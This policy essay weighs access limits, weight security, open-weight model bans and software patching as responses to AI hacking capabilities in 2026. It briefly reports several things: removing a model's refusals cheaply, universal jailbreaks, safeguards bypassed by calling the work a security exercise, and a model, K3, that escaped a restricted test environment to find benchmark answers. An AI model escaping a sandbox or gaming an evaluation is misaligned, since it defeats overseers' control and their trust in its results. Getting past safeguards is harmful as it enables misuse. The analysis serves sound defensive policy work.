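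**Much of the harm fell on defenders.** Trusted partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Partners probably kept the older Mythos Preview, since the order did not name it. But on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the partners missing from the June 26 list, including foreign ones.

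Nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts feared that companies would remove useful security abilities to avoid the same treatment. Moussouris thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra refusals partly support that view.

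The financial damage seems to have been mostly temporary. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that between half and three-quarters of the harm to Anthropic's worst-case prospects disappeared when the controls ended. The less visible effect on research and future releases is harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected the order to have a "chilling effect" on research and to make OpenAI think twice before its next release.

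In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the reasoning of the directive's defenders. They argue that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later, because officials can lift a suspension but may not be able to undo a serious attack. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Kessler also pointed to the order's lasting effect on companies, which now know that Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the voluntary process.

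That is a reasonable case for a suspension of a few days with a published test for ending it. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice," and the House members had to ask what would end it. The order also restricted access by nationality, which fits a concern about foreign spies but does not address a jailbreak, since the same prompt works for an American criminal. It did not cover the other companies' models that gave the same answers.

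Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks would give officials a better basis for decisions. It would rate each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion.

### Protecting weights and answers

Account limits do not restrict someone who has stolen the model's weights. Theft matters most for the models a company is holding back, because they have no public equivalent. A developer that postpones a release without securing the weights gives thieves more time to steal them.

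Companies can keep the weights encrypted, restrict which employees can reach them, and require two people to approve any copy. They can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. If those machines can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the model takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit hardly affects customers because text takes up so little data that one megabyte a second is enough to stream about 5,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second. Larger services would spread customers over more machines and cap each group separately.

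American law mostly requires companies to describe such protections. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill would require large developers to publish a plan that covers the security of their model weights, much as state laws already do. Publishing a plan lets outsiders criticize weak security but sets no minimum standard. Export law could go further here than it could with Fable 5, because giving a foreigner the weights themselves probably does count as releasing technology.

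Unlike most restrictions, weight security has almost no effect on honest users. Its main drawback is that it slows the developer's own researchers. It is useful whether or not dangerous capabilities spread, but for different lengths of time. If a capability stays scarce, a stolen copy could be the only way an outsider gets it for years. If it spreads, a copy loses most of its value once a comparable open model appears, though by then the company will have a newer model to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the realistic benefit is protection against criminals and insiders.

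Distillation is a slower way to take a model's abilities, and developers cannot prevent it completely because the model exists to answer questions. They look for accounts that send prompts systematically, check who their customers are, limit how much each can ask, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitator. A careful rival can stay under most of these limits, since a million prompts spread over 10,000 accounts is only 100 per account, which looks like ordinary use. Much of the protection therefore depends on identity checks, which are hardest on small foreign businesses with little paperwork.

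Safeguards against misuse also hinder the distillation of dangerous capabilities in particular, which may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. A rival who wanted to copy Mythos 5's attack code would need access to the model, which only trusted partners have. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Blocking distillation probably makes rivals take longer to catch up, but nobody has measured how much longer.

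### Company pauses and government approval

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a stricter version of staged release. As he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

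The pause on releases has the clearer benefit against misuse. It keeps attackers away from a new model while the filters are too weak, and still lets Anthropic admit trusted partners. But it applies to one company, and if a competitor releases a model with the same abilities behind filters no better than Anthropic's, attackers can use that instead. The training delay does even less to hold back the capability. AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

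Government approval would bind every company in the country. Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three is law. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) described an earlier draft by Senate negotiators that combined the power to block models with a legal duty of care and would have overridden state AI laws. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

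Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media, and that relying on voluntary promises from AI companies would repeat the mistake. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the related argument that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers whose commercial interests do not always match the public's. Anthropic itself writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

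Opponents of licensing worry that it would benefit the biggest companies. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, made sure the June executive order avoided licensing because he thought it would let those companies capture their regulator. An approval process that costs millions of dollars and takes months is a nuisance for Google but may keep a startup out of the market. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

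Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for restrictions that respond to harm that has not yet happened, fall on people who would not cause the harm, or bypass the normal process of making law. The June directive did all three. An approval law would still be precautionary and fall on developers, but Congress would have debated it, and companies could know the standard in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time if the government did it well.

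The June episode is the best argument for some such law, whatever its exact form. Without one, officials who fear a model can only send private letters to individual companies, and Just Security expects more of these letters. Supporters of an approval law should also design it to account for delays. If nobody may use a model during a three-month review, defenders wait as long as everyone else. A law could let trusted defenders use the model during the review if they meet security requirements like those for Glasswing partners.

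### What limited access achieves in either future

Staged release adds a little time and also preserves the lag described earlier, which is useful only if attackers cannot use the closed model itself. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with weak safeguards, attackers would have had the capability at once, and the months before an open equivalent arrived would not have protected anyone.

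An example with invented figures shows how much depends on who gets access. Suppose preparation takes a defender 12 months without the model and 8 months with it, and an open equivalent appears after 6 months. A defender who gets access halfway through works at the faster rate from then on.

| Policy | Months exposed, partners | Months exposed, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once, and the safeguards fail | 8 | 8 |
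| Partners only, never widened | 2 | 6 |
| Partners first, everyone from month 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Partners first, everyone from month 3, and the safeguards hold | 2 | 3 |

Under the first policy, attackers have the model from the start and defenders are ready in month 8. Under the second, attackers must wait for the open model. Partners are ready two months after it appears, while everyone else needs until month 12. Opening access in month 3 helps non-partners most, because they have done a quarter of the work by then and can finish the rest in six months. But if the safeguards fail in month 3, attackers get access too, and exposure rises to five months for partners and six for everyone else. Anthropic's November pause is meant to avoid this danger.

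Staged release works only if partners use their early access to fix flaws. A partner that leaves the flaws unfixed is no safer in month 6 than one that never had the model. That can easily happen. There were only 75 fixes out of 530 reports in May.

A limit that stays in place after month 6 no longer keeps the capability from attackers, but it still delays defenders' access. Defenders could download the open model themselves, and a large bank might, but a hospital without programmers would struggle, and an allied government may not want to run a Chinese model on its most sensitive code. During the June shutdown, Nozomi Networks' chief executive, Edgard Capdevielle, told SC Media that defenders are bound by policy and attackers are not. That was only partly true in June, since no open model could then match Mythos 5. It is truer now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are out, which happened five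 months after Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

If dangerous capabilities stay scarce, limits on access protect for much longer. An outsider has to steal the weights, break the safeguards or deceive a partner, so careful vetting and weight security make a large difference. The limits also do more harm over time, because honest users go without the model for years. Once defenders have finished preparing, there is less reason to make other users wait. A limit kept for years also lets the developer, or the officials who approve its partners, choose which companies and countries get the best tools.

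Those who want stricter limits can reasonably argue that safeguards always fail eventually, as Anthropic concedes, so a general release should wait until defenders are ready rather than until the filters look good. They can also argue that an open model with similar scores may still lack the most dangerous skills. For instance, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 only at attacking networks. This is a good reason to lift limits one skill at a time. If open models can already carry out routine network attacks, refusing to help a hospital test its network against them protects nobody, but a developer can still restrict help with writing exploits for new browser flaws.

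The strongest argument for limits without a fixed end date concerns models that could help design a pathogen. Early access to a hacking model lets defenders repair the flaws that attackers would use, but early access to a model that could help design a pathogen does much less for defenders if cures arrive as slowly as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Biology also has far fewer legitimate users, so a developer could admit most of the laboratories that need the capability and still keep the public out. Such limits are therefore easier to defend in biology, at least until an open model offers the same help. After that, they protect as little as limits on hacking models do.

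## Limits on open-weight models

Limits on access work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once the weights are published, people save copies, share them and build other products from them. The developer can delete the original file and a government can order websites to take it down, but neither can reach the copies that criminals already have.

A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China contrasts open-weight models with radio equipment on a cell tower, which a crew can remove. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an example from the committees' report in which Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on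 one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Governments can ban the publication of open-weight models, ban the use of certain foreign models, restrict what public bodies buy, or make companies record which models they run. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data.

### What publication removes

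Most of the protection around a closed model runs on the developer's computers.

| Safeguard on a closed model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters that read prompts and answers | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
| Identity checks, bans and limits on use | Gone |
| Monitoring for patterns of abuse | Gone |
| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | Reach only people who download a new version |
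| Training the model to refuse | Stays until someone trains it out |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Stays until someone teaches the model what is missing |

Refusals are cheap to remove. According to the House committees, someone cut the refusal rate of the newest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Even without such changes, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

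Closed models have weaknesses too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. xAI and Google can fix such a jailbreak for every user at once, but Z.ai can do so only on its own service. Publishing a model therefore adds the most danger when closed models of similar ability have effective safeguards. If those models were easy to jailbreak, attackers would gain much less from an open one.

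The strongest open models are too large for most amateurs to run on their own hardware, which restores a little protection. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. But anyone can rent the chips by the hour or pay a hosting company that already runs the model.

### Moonshot's test of removing training data

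Leaving something out of a model's training is one of the few protections that remain after its weights are published. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and published in full on November 4.

Moonshot noticed that its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributes the rise to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

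It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the security material | 81.0% |
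| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard. It indicates that removing the data reduced hacking ability. The model seems to have lost little ordinary skill, since the released version came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

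The reduction was also small. K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. If attempts at a task were independent, which is a rough approximation, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered version on about 54%. The released model would solve 89% of the tasks with four attempts and 94% with five, so one or two extra attempts would make up the difference. In practice, the model probably fails repeatedly on some flaws, so the removal may protect those better than this estimate suggests.

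K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so the removal could not affect what K3 had already learned in its main training run. Earlier removal might achieve more. But much hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming, because a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it. A developer can't remove all of that skill and still sell a good coding assistant.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further on public hacking material, and Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 show how much further training can add. The figures also come from Moonshot's own test. Even with the skill removed, the released model later matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network attack tests, so Moonshot gave the public an ability that Anthropic had kept for trusted partners.

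Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capabilities should spread gradually, and that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

But a closed model that has been public for three months may still refuse to help with hacking, as Fable 5 mostly does. An attacker can then get more help from a weaker open model. Moonshot's rule also has no upper limit, because the level it allows rises whenever closed models improve. In June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington research group, argued instead that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do in absolute terms as well as by how far behind they are. That would set the limit on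 publication at a fixed level of capability.

Removing training data may work better against biological weapons than against hacking. Most customers of a coding assistant never need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a developer could remove much more data about pathogens than about hacking without losing those customers. Moonshot tested only hacking, so its results are not evidence either way on biological weapons.

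### Whether one country can stop publication

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet when its weights came out on July 27, 2026, and its release started an argument in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from that summer, defends open models, arguing that they increase competition and let customers control their own data.

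An American ban on publishing open-weight models would do little to delay attackers while stronger Chinese models remain available. At launch, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was much closer to the closed frontier in general ability than Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, so losing Ergo would not put attackers any further behind the frontier. In the House committees' ranking, the best American open model is in tenth place, behind six Chinese ones.

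The ban would make preparation harder. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into it. Under the ban, an American company that wanted to run a model on its own machines, perhaps because its data is confidential, would have to use a Chinese one or do without.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the US abandoned open-weight models, Chinese developers would supply the rest of the world, with whatever safeguards they chose. An earlier US government report, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that restricting American weights could lead other governments to restrict open systems too and further fragment the internet.

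A Chinese ban would have a larger effect. If Chinese companies stopped publishing open-weight models and American ones did not, the lag on general ability would grow by about 111 days, the difference between the lags of K3.1 Pro and Ergo at launch. This estimate assumes Ergo did not depend on Chinese open models.

Supporters of limits can reply that the strongest open models come from a small number of companies, nearly all of them under US or Chinese jurisdiction. Training a model of K3's size takes money, data and thousands of chips, so an agreement among perhaps a dozen developers could cover the models that matter most. It would also be easier to verify than most AI agreements, because companies publish weights openly, whereas a government can hide a training run.

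The agreement's weak point is that a single breach is permanent. More companies will also be able to reach any given capability as training gets cheaper, so the agreement could probably hold back a new capability for a year or two before it needed many more members or a higher limit.

Beijing has shown some interest in holding models back. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the controls would cover the highest-ranked models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

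The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure. In July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

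CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. The details suggest the shift would be partial. The draft would leave most AI technology freely exportable, simplify licenses for open-source exports, and not apply to technology that is already public. Its effect depends heavily on whether the final rules treat the first publication of a model's weights as an export. If they don't, a company could avoid the controls by publishing the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were already available for download when EconoTimes covered the proposal.

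China also has reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." Open release also helps companies that trail the leaders win customers. This motive may weaken as these companies try to make more money, and the committees note that new Chinese licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

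Hedlin thinks the United States and China could more easily agree to limit open-weight models if the United States had strong ones too. Both governments would then give up something comparable. As long as only China makes good open models, an American proposal to limit them would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

If American companies catch up by publishing models at least as strong as K3.1 Pro, they could shorten the lag, because attackers can use those models too. Hedlin expects American developers to find better ways to remove dangerous abilities and make safeguards harder to strip out, and to share those methods with China. Moonshot's result suggests that this will take more than removing security data late in training, at least for hacking.

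### Bans on use, purchasing rules and inventories

The House committees are mainly concerned about American companies that depend on Chinese models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a scale it considers non-trivial, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. Over one year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models.

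The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. They do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law in their report.

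These are reasons to be careful about where a Chinese model runs, but they don't show that restricting its use would prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore the rule. In an example the committees cite, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A law telling banks which models they may use would not have stopped the attack.

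A general ban on using Chinese models would be expensive and useless against misuse, whether or not dangerous capabilities spread. DoorDash says it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

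The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban. These limits are easier to justify than a general ban because a model that writes insecure code for a power company creates openings for any attacker, whatever AI the attacker uses. The government can also choose its own suppliers without restricting everyone else, and it can reverse the rule.

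To enforce limits on open-weight models, officials have to know which models companies are running. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two of the committees' proposals for finding out: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials," which lists the models and other AI components inside a product. If testers find a flaw in a model, a hospital with such a list can check whether any of the products it uses contain that model.

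The list is only as reliable as the information suppliers provide. A company that buys a product built on a renamed model may not know which model it is using. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, knew the original model but Cursor's users did not, so requiring suppliers to disclose it would have helped those users.

The Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The purpose is to discourage companies from using those models. A private inventory that covers models from every country would be more useful for finding flaws, since American models can also write insecure code.

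### Verdicts by future

| Measure | If capabilities stay scarce | If they spread | Cost if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading developers agree not to publish models above a set level of danger | Keeps the capability from most amateurs | Delays the spread, probably by months | Users go without some strong open models |
| One country bans publication | Useful if its developers alone could publish the capability | Wasted while others publish | Defenders and researchers lose tools, and the market concentrates |
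| One country bans the use of foreign models | Wasted against misuse | Wasted against misuse | Companies have to replace working systems |
| Purchasing rules for government and critical functions | Keep untrusted models out of sensitive places | The same | Small, if exceptions are available |
| Inventories | Help operators find flawed models | The same | Paperwork |
| Removing dangerous training data | Makes an open release less harmful | Slows the less skilled attackers | Some loss of useful ability |

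The value of a one-country ban on open-weight models depends on the capability. For routine hacking, several Chinese companies already offer capable open models. But for a capability that no one has released, such as reliable help with making a pathogen, one country's developers could be the first to make it widely available, and stopping them might matter a great deal.

If dangerous capabilities spread anyway, the ban does harm as well as failing to help. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) points out that many companies can host an open model, and that competition among them pushes its price toward the cost of computing. Without that competition, hospitals, small security firms and university researchers must accept the prices and terms of a few closed developers, while attackers continue to use the foreign model.

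Concern about losing control of AI strengthens the case for an agreement. In August, K3 got out of a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. The developer of a closed model can shut it down if it behaves this way, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open model.

### Options short of a ban

Özcan and colleagues recommend tiered release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed. Moonshot did something similar when it offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the weights. If developers waited 30 days, government testers could examine a model while it is still possible to withhold the weights, and hosting companies could prepare filters. Users would get the weights a month later. A government can impose this wait only on its own developers, but it is short enough that others might adopt it voluntarily.

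A government could allow developers to publish any model that is no better at dangerous tasks than the open models people can already download, since its release would give attackers little they did not have. This limit would stay low while dangerous capabilities are scarce and rise if foreign companies publish stronger models, so that American developers could publish comparable ones. The main weakness is that the rule depends on testing each capability separately, because a model that is ordinary at hacking may be unusually good at biology. The rule also lets the least careful publisher in the world raise the limit by releasing a more dangerous model.

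**Filters at hosting companies.** Most users of very large open models are likely to rent access from a hosting company. The host can therefore restore some of the protection lost when the weights were published, for example with Shieldstral, a small open model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images. This would deter amateurs who rent a ready-made service, but not a group that rents only the chips and installs the weights itself.

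Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose a trade with the leading developers. American companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return for this protection, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. At present, American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them, and leading developers don't publish even their older models, partly for fear of distillation.

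Giving American developers legal protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a fixed schedule works well if dangerous capabilities become widespread. Defenders get dependable American models, and companies can share information about attacks without fearing a lawsuit. If dangerous capabilities stay scarce, safety depends on the evaluators, who need the authority to stop a release and a standard strict enough to catch a model that would be the first to give the public a dangerous capability. The schedule puts pressure on them to approve models, because businesses will be waiting for the next one and a developer that misses the date could lose its legal protection. The law could reduce that pressure by letting a developer whose model fails evaluation meet the schedule by publishing an older model instead.

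**Payment for safer open models.** Hedlin proposes that the US government promise money, probably tens of billions of dollars, for American open models, to be paid only when a developer delivers one that meets set standards of performance and safety. If the government required developers to show that others could not cheaply restore the dangerous abilities removed from a model, the money would also support research that Moonshot's experiment leaves unfinished. If the government mostly rewarded performance, the money would help shorten the lag.

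## Hardening software and infrastructure

Restrictions on AI models can slow the spread of hacking ability, but they don't fix the software flaws that hackers exploit. To fix a flaw, people have to find it, report it to the software's maintainers, write a patch, ship it to users, and install it on each machine. A machine stays vulnerable to that flaw until its owner installs the patch.

In 2026, a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, went through all five steps more or less in public. The flaw let a stranger run code on a web server.

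### Finding, reporting and fixing a flaw

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public fund, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a developer noticed signs of another in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody could work out how an attacker would use it, and the team had more pressing bugs. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) from The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of the security work on the language.

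Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that Calif was working within Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted hacking models. AI-assisted audits like this one can greatly shorten the search for bugs. They also change which bugs a maintainer can safely ignore. In 2024, PHP's developers reasonably put off fixing a bug that nobody knew how to exploit, and two years later it became an emergency. Maintainers who get access to a stronger model should probably run it on their postponed bugs before they look for new ones.

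It also matters that two teams reported the flaw on the same day. Security researchers usually give a software maker up to 90 days to ship a fix before they publish what they found. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand objects that this custom assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows. OpenAI and Calif both knew about the PHP flaw by August 11, and the security company Wiz knew by August 24, so an attacker could have known too.

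AI makes a bug report easy to write, but a person still has to check it. Mozilla said that AI-written reports to open-source projects were known as plausible-looking junk until a few months earlier, and that their quality then improved very quickly (Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that PHP's security team of volunteers and paid contractors still reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. From July to October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, which is about seven for each confirmed flaw.

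Paying for staff helps most directly at this step. The foundation took on one developer in July to sort reports and fix flaws, and another in September to work on hardening. The team uses AI to group reports of the same flaw, but a person makes every decision. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports are still rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and large technology companies that use PHP don't pay their share.

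PHP's developers had several ways to repair the memory problem, and each carried a risk. One might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another would force many add-on developers to change their code. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on which risk to take, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of people. The team is now changing its rules so that a majority can decide. After Calif's report, the fix became the top priority for everyone the foundation pays to work on security, and it came out 71 days later.

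### The PHP emergency of October 2026

By autumn the team had a second, related flaw to fix, and researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The plan was to give the fixes privately to the biggest hosting companies, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers learned of the flaws. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. The PHP team published the fixes the next day, less than 23 hours after the leak.

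Everyone else then had to install the fixes at once. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages (EconoTimes, *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026). Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

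Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak. Whittaker suspects that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attack activity became widespread soon after the fixes appeared. But the mass break-ins that many people expected did not come in the first days. By October 26, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

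Whittaker credits the early warning given to large hosts, and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Later accounts were more alarming. On November 4, Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described a PHP2Shell attack that was ravaging servers. The accounts are compatible if the large hosts were safe early and many smaller operators were not.

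Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The sites that went offline seem to have made a reasonable choice, because they had to decide before anyone knew how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and a short closure does less damage than an intruder in control of the server. On November 19 the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators who had patched in October had to patch again 29 days later.

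### Getting fixes installed

The October release covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5. Anyone on an older version had to upgrade or find someone to adapt the fix, and Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions. Replacing unsupported software ahead of time is tedious, but it lets administrators install an emergency fix as a routine update.

Automatic updates remove most of the delay on phones and browsers. Hospitals and factories cannot always use them, because staff often have to check that a fix won't crash the system and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Their caution is justified, since a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. An operator can limit this danger by updating a tenth of its machines first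 and the rest a few hours later if nothing breaks.

Some systems will stay unpatched whatever their owners do, so the owners also need recovery plans. A hospital can keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, practice restoring them, and rehearse working on paper for a day. In June the cybersecurity leaders of the Five Eyes alliance told boards and executives that they must not only have controls but also be confident the controls will work in a real incident (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Tested backups help an organization recover from a fire or from an attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

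### What a published fix tells attackers

Epoch AI tested how much an unsophisticated hacker with an open-weight model could do with a published security fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model had up to 48 hours for each version of the browser and could use only what was public when that version came out.

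GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening the attacker's web page would have let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole effort cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner starting from scratch could not have repeated it for $1,000. But a criminal group would have to pay for the preparation only once.

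The researchers had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no safeguard interrupted it. Anthropic's researchers found the same weakness in their own simulated tests, where simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Google's Chrome browser withstood the attacks, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on it too. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed in the October 27 release. Extra layers of protection inside a program can therefore stop an attacker who knows about one flaw.

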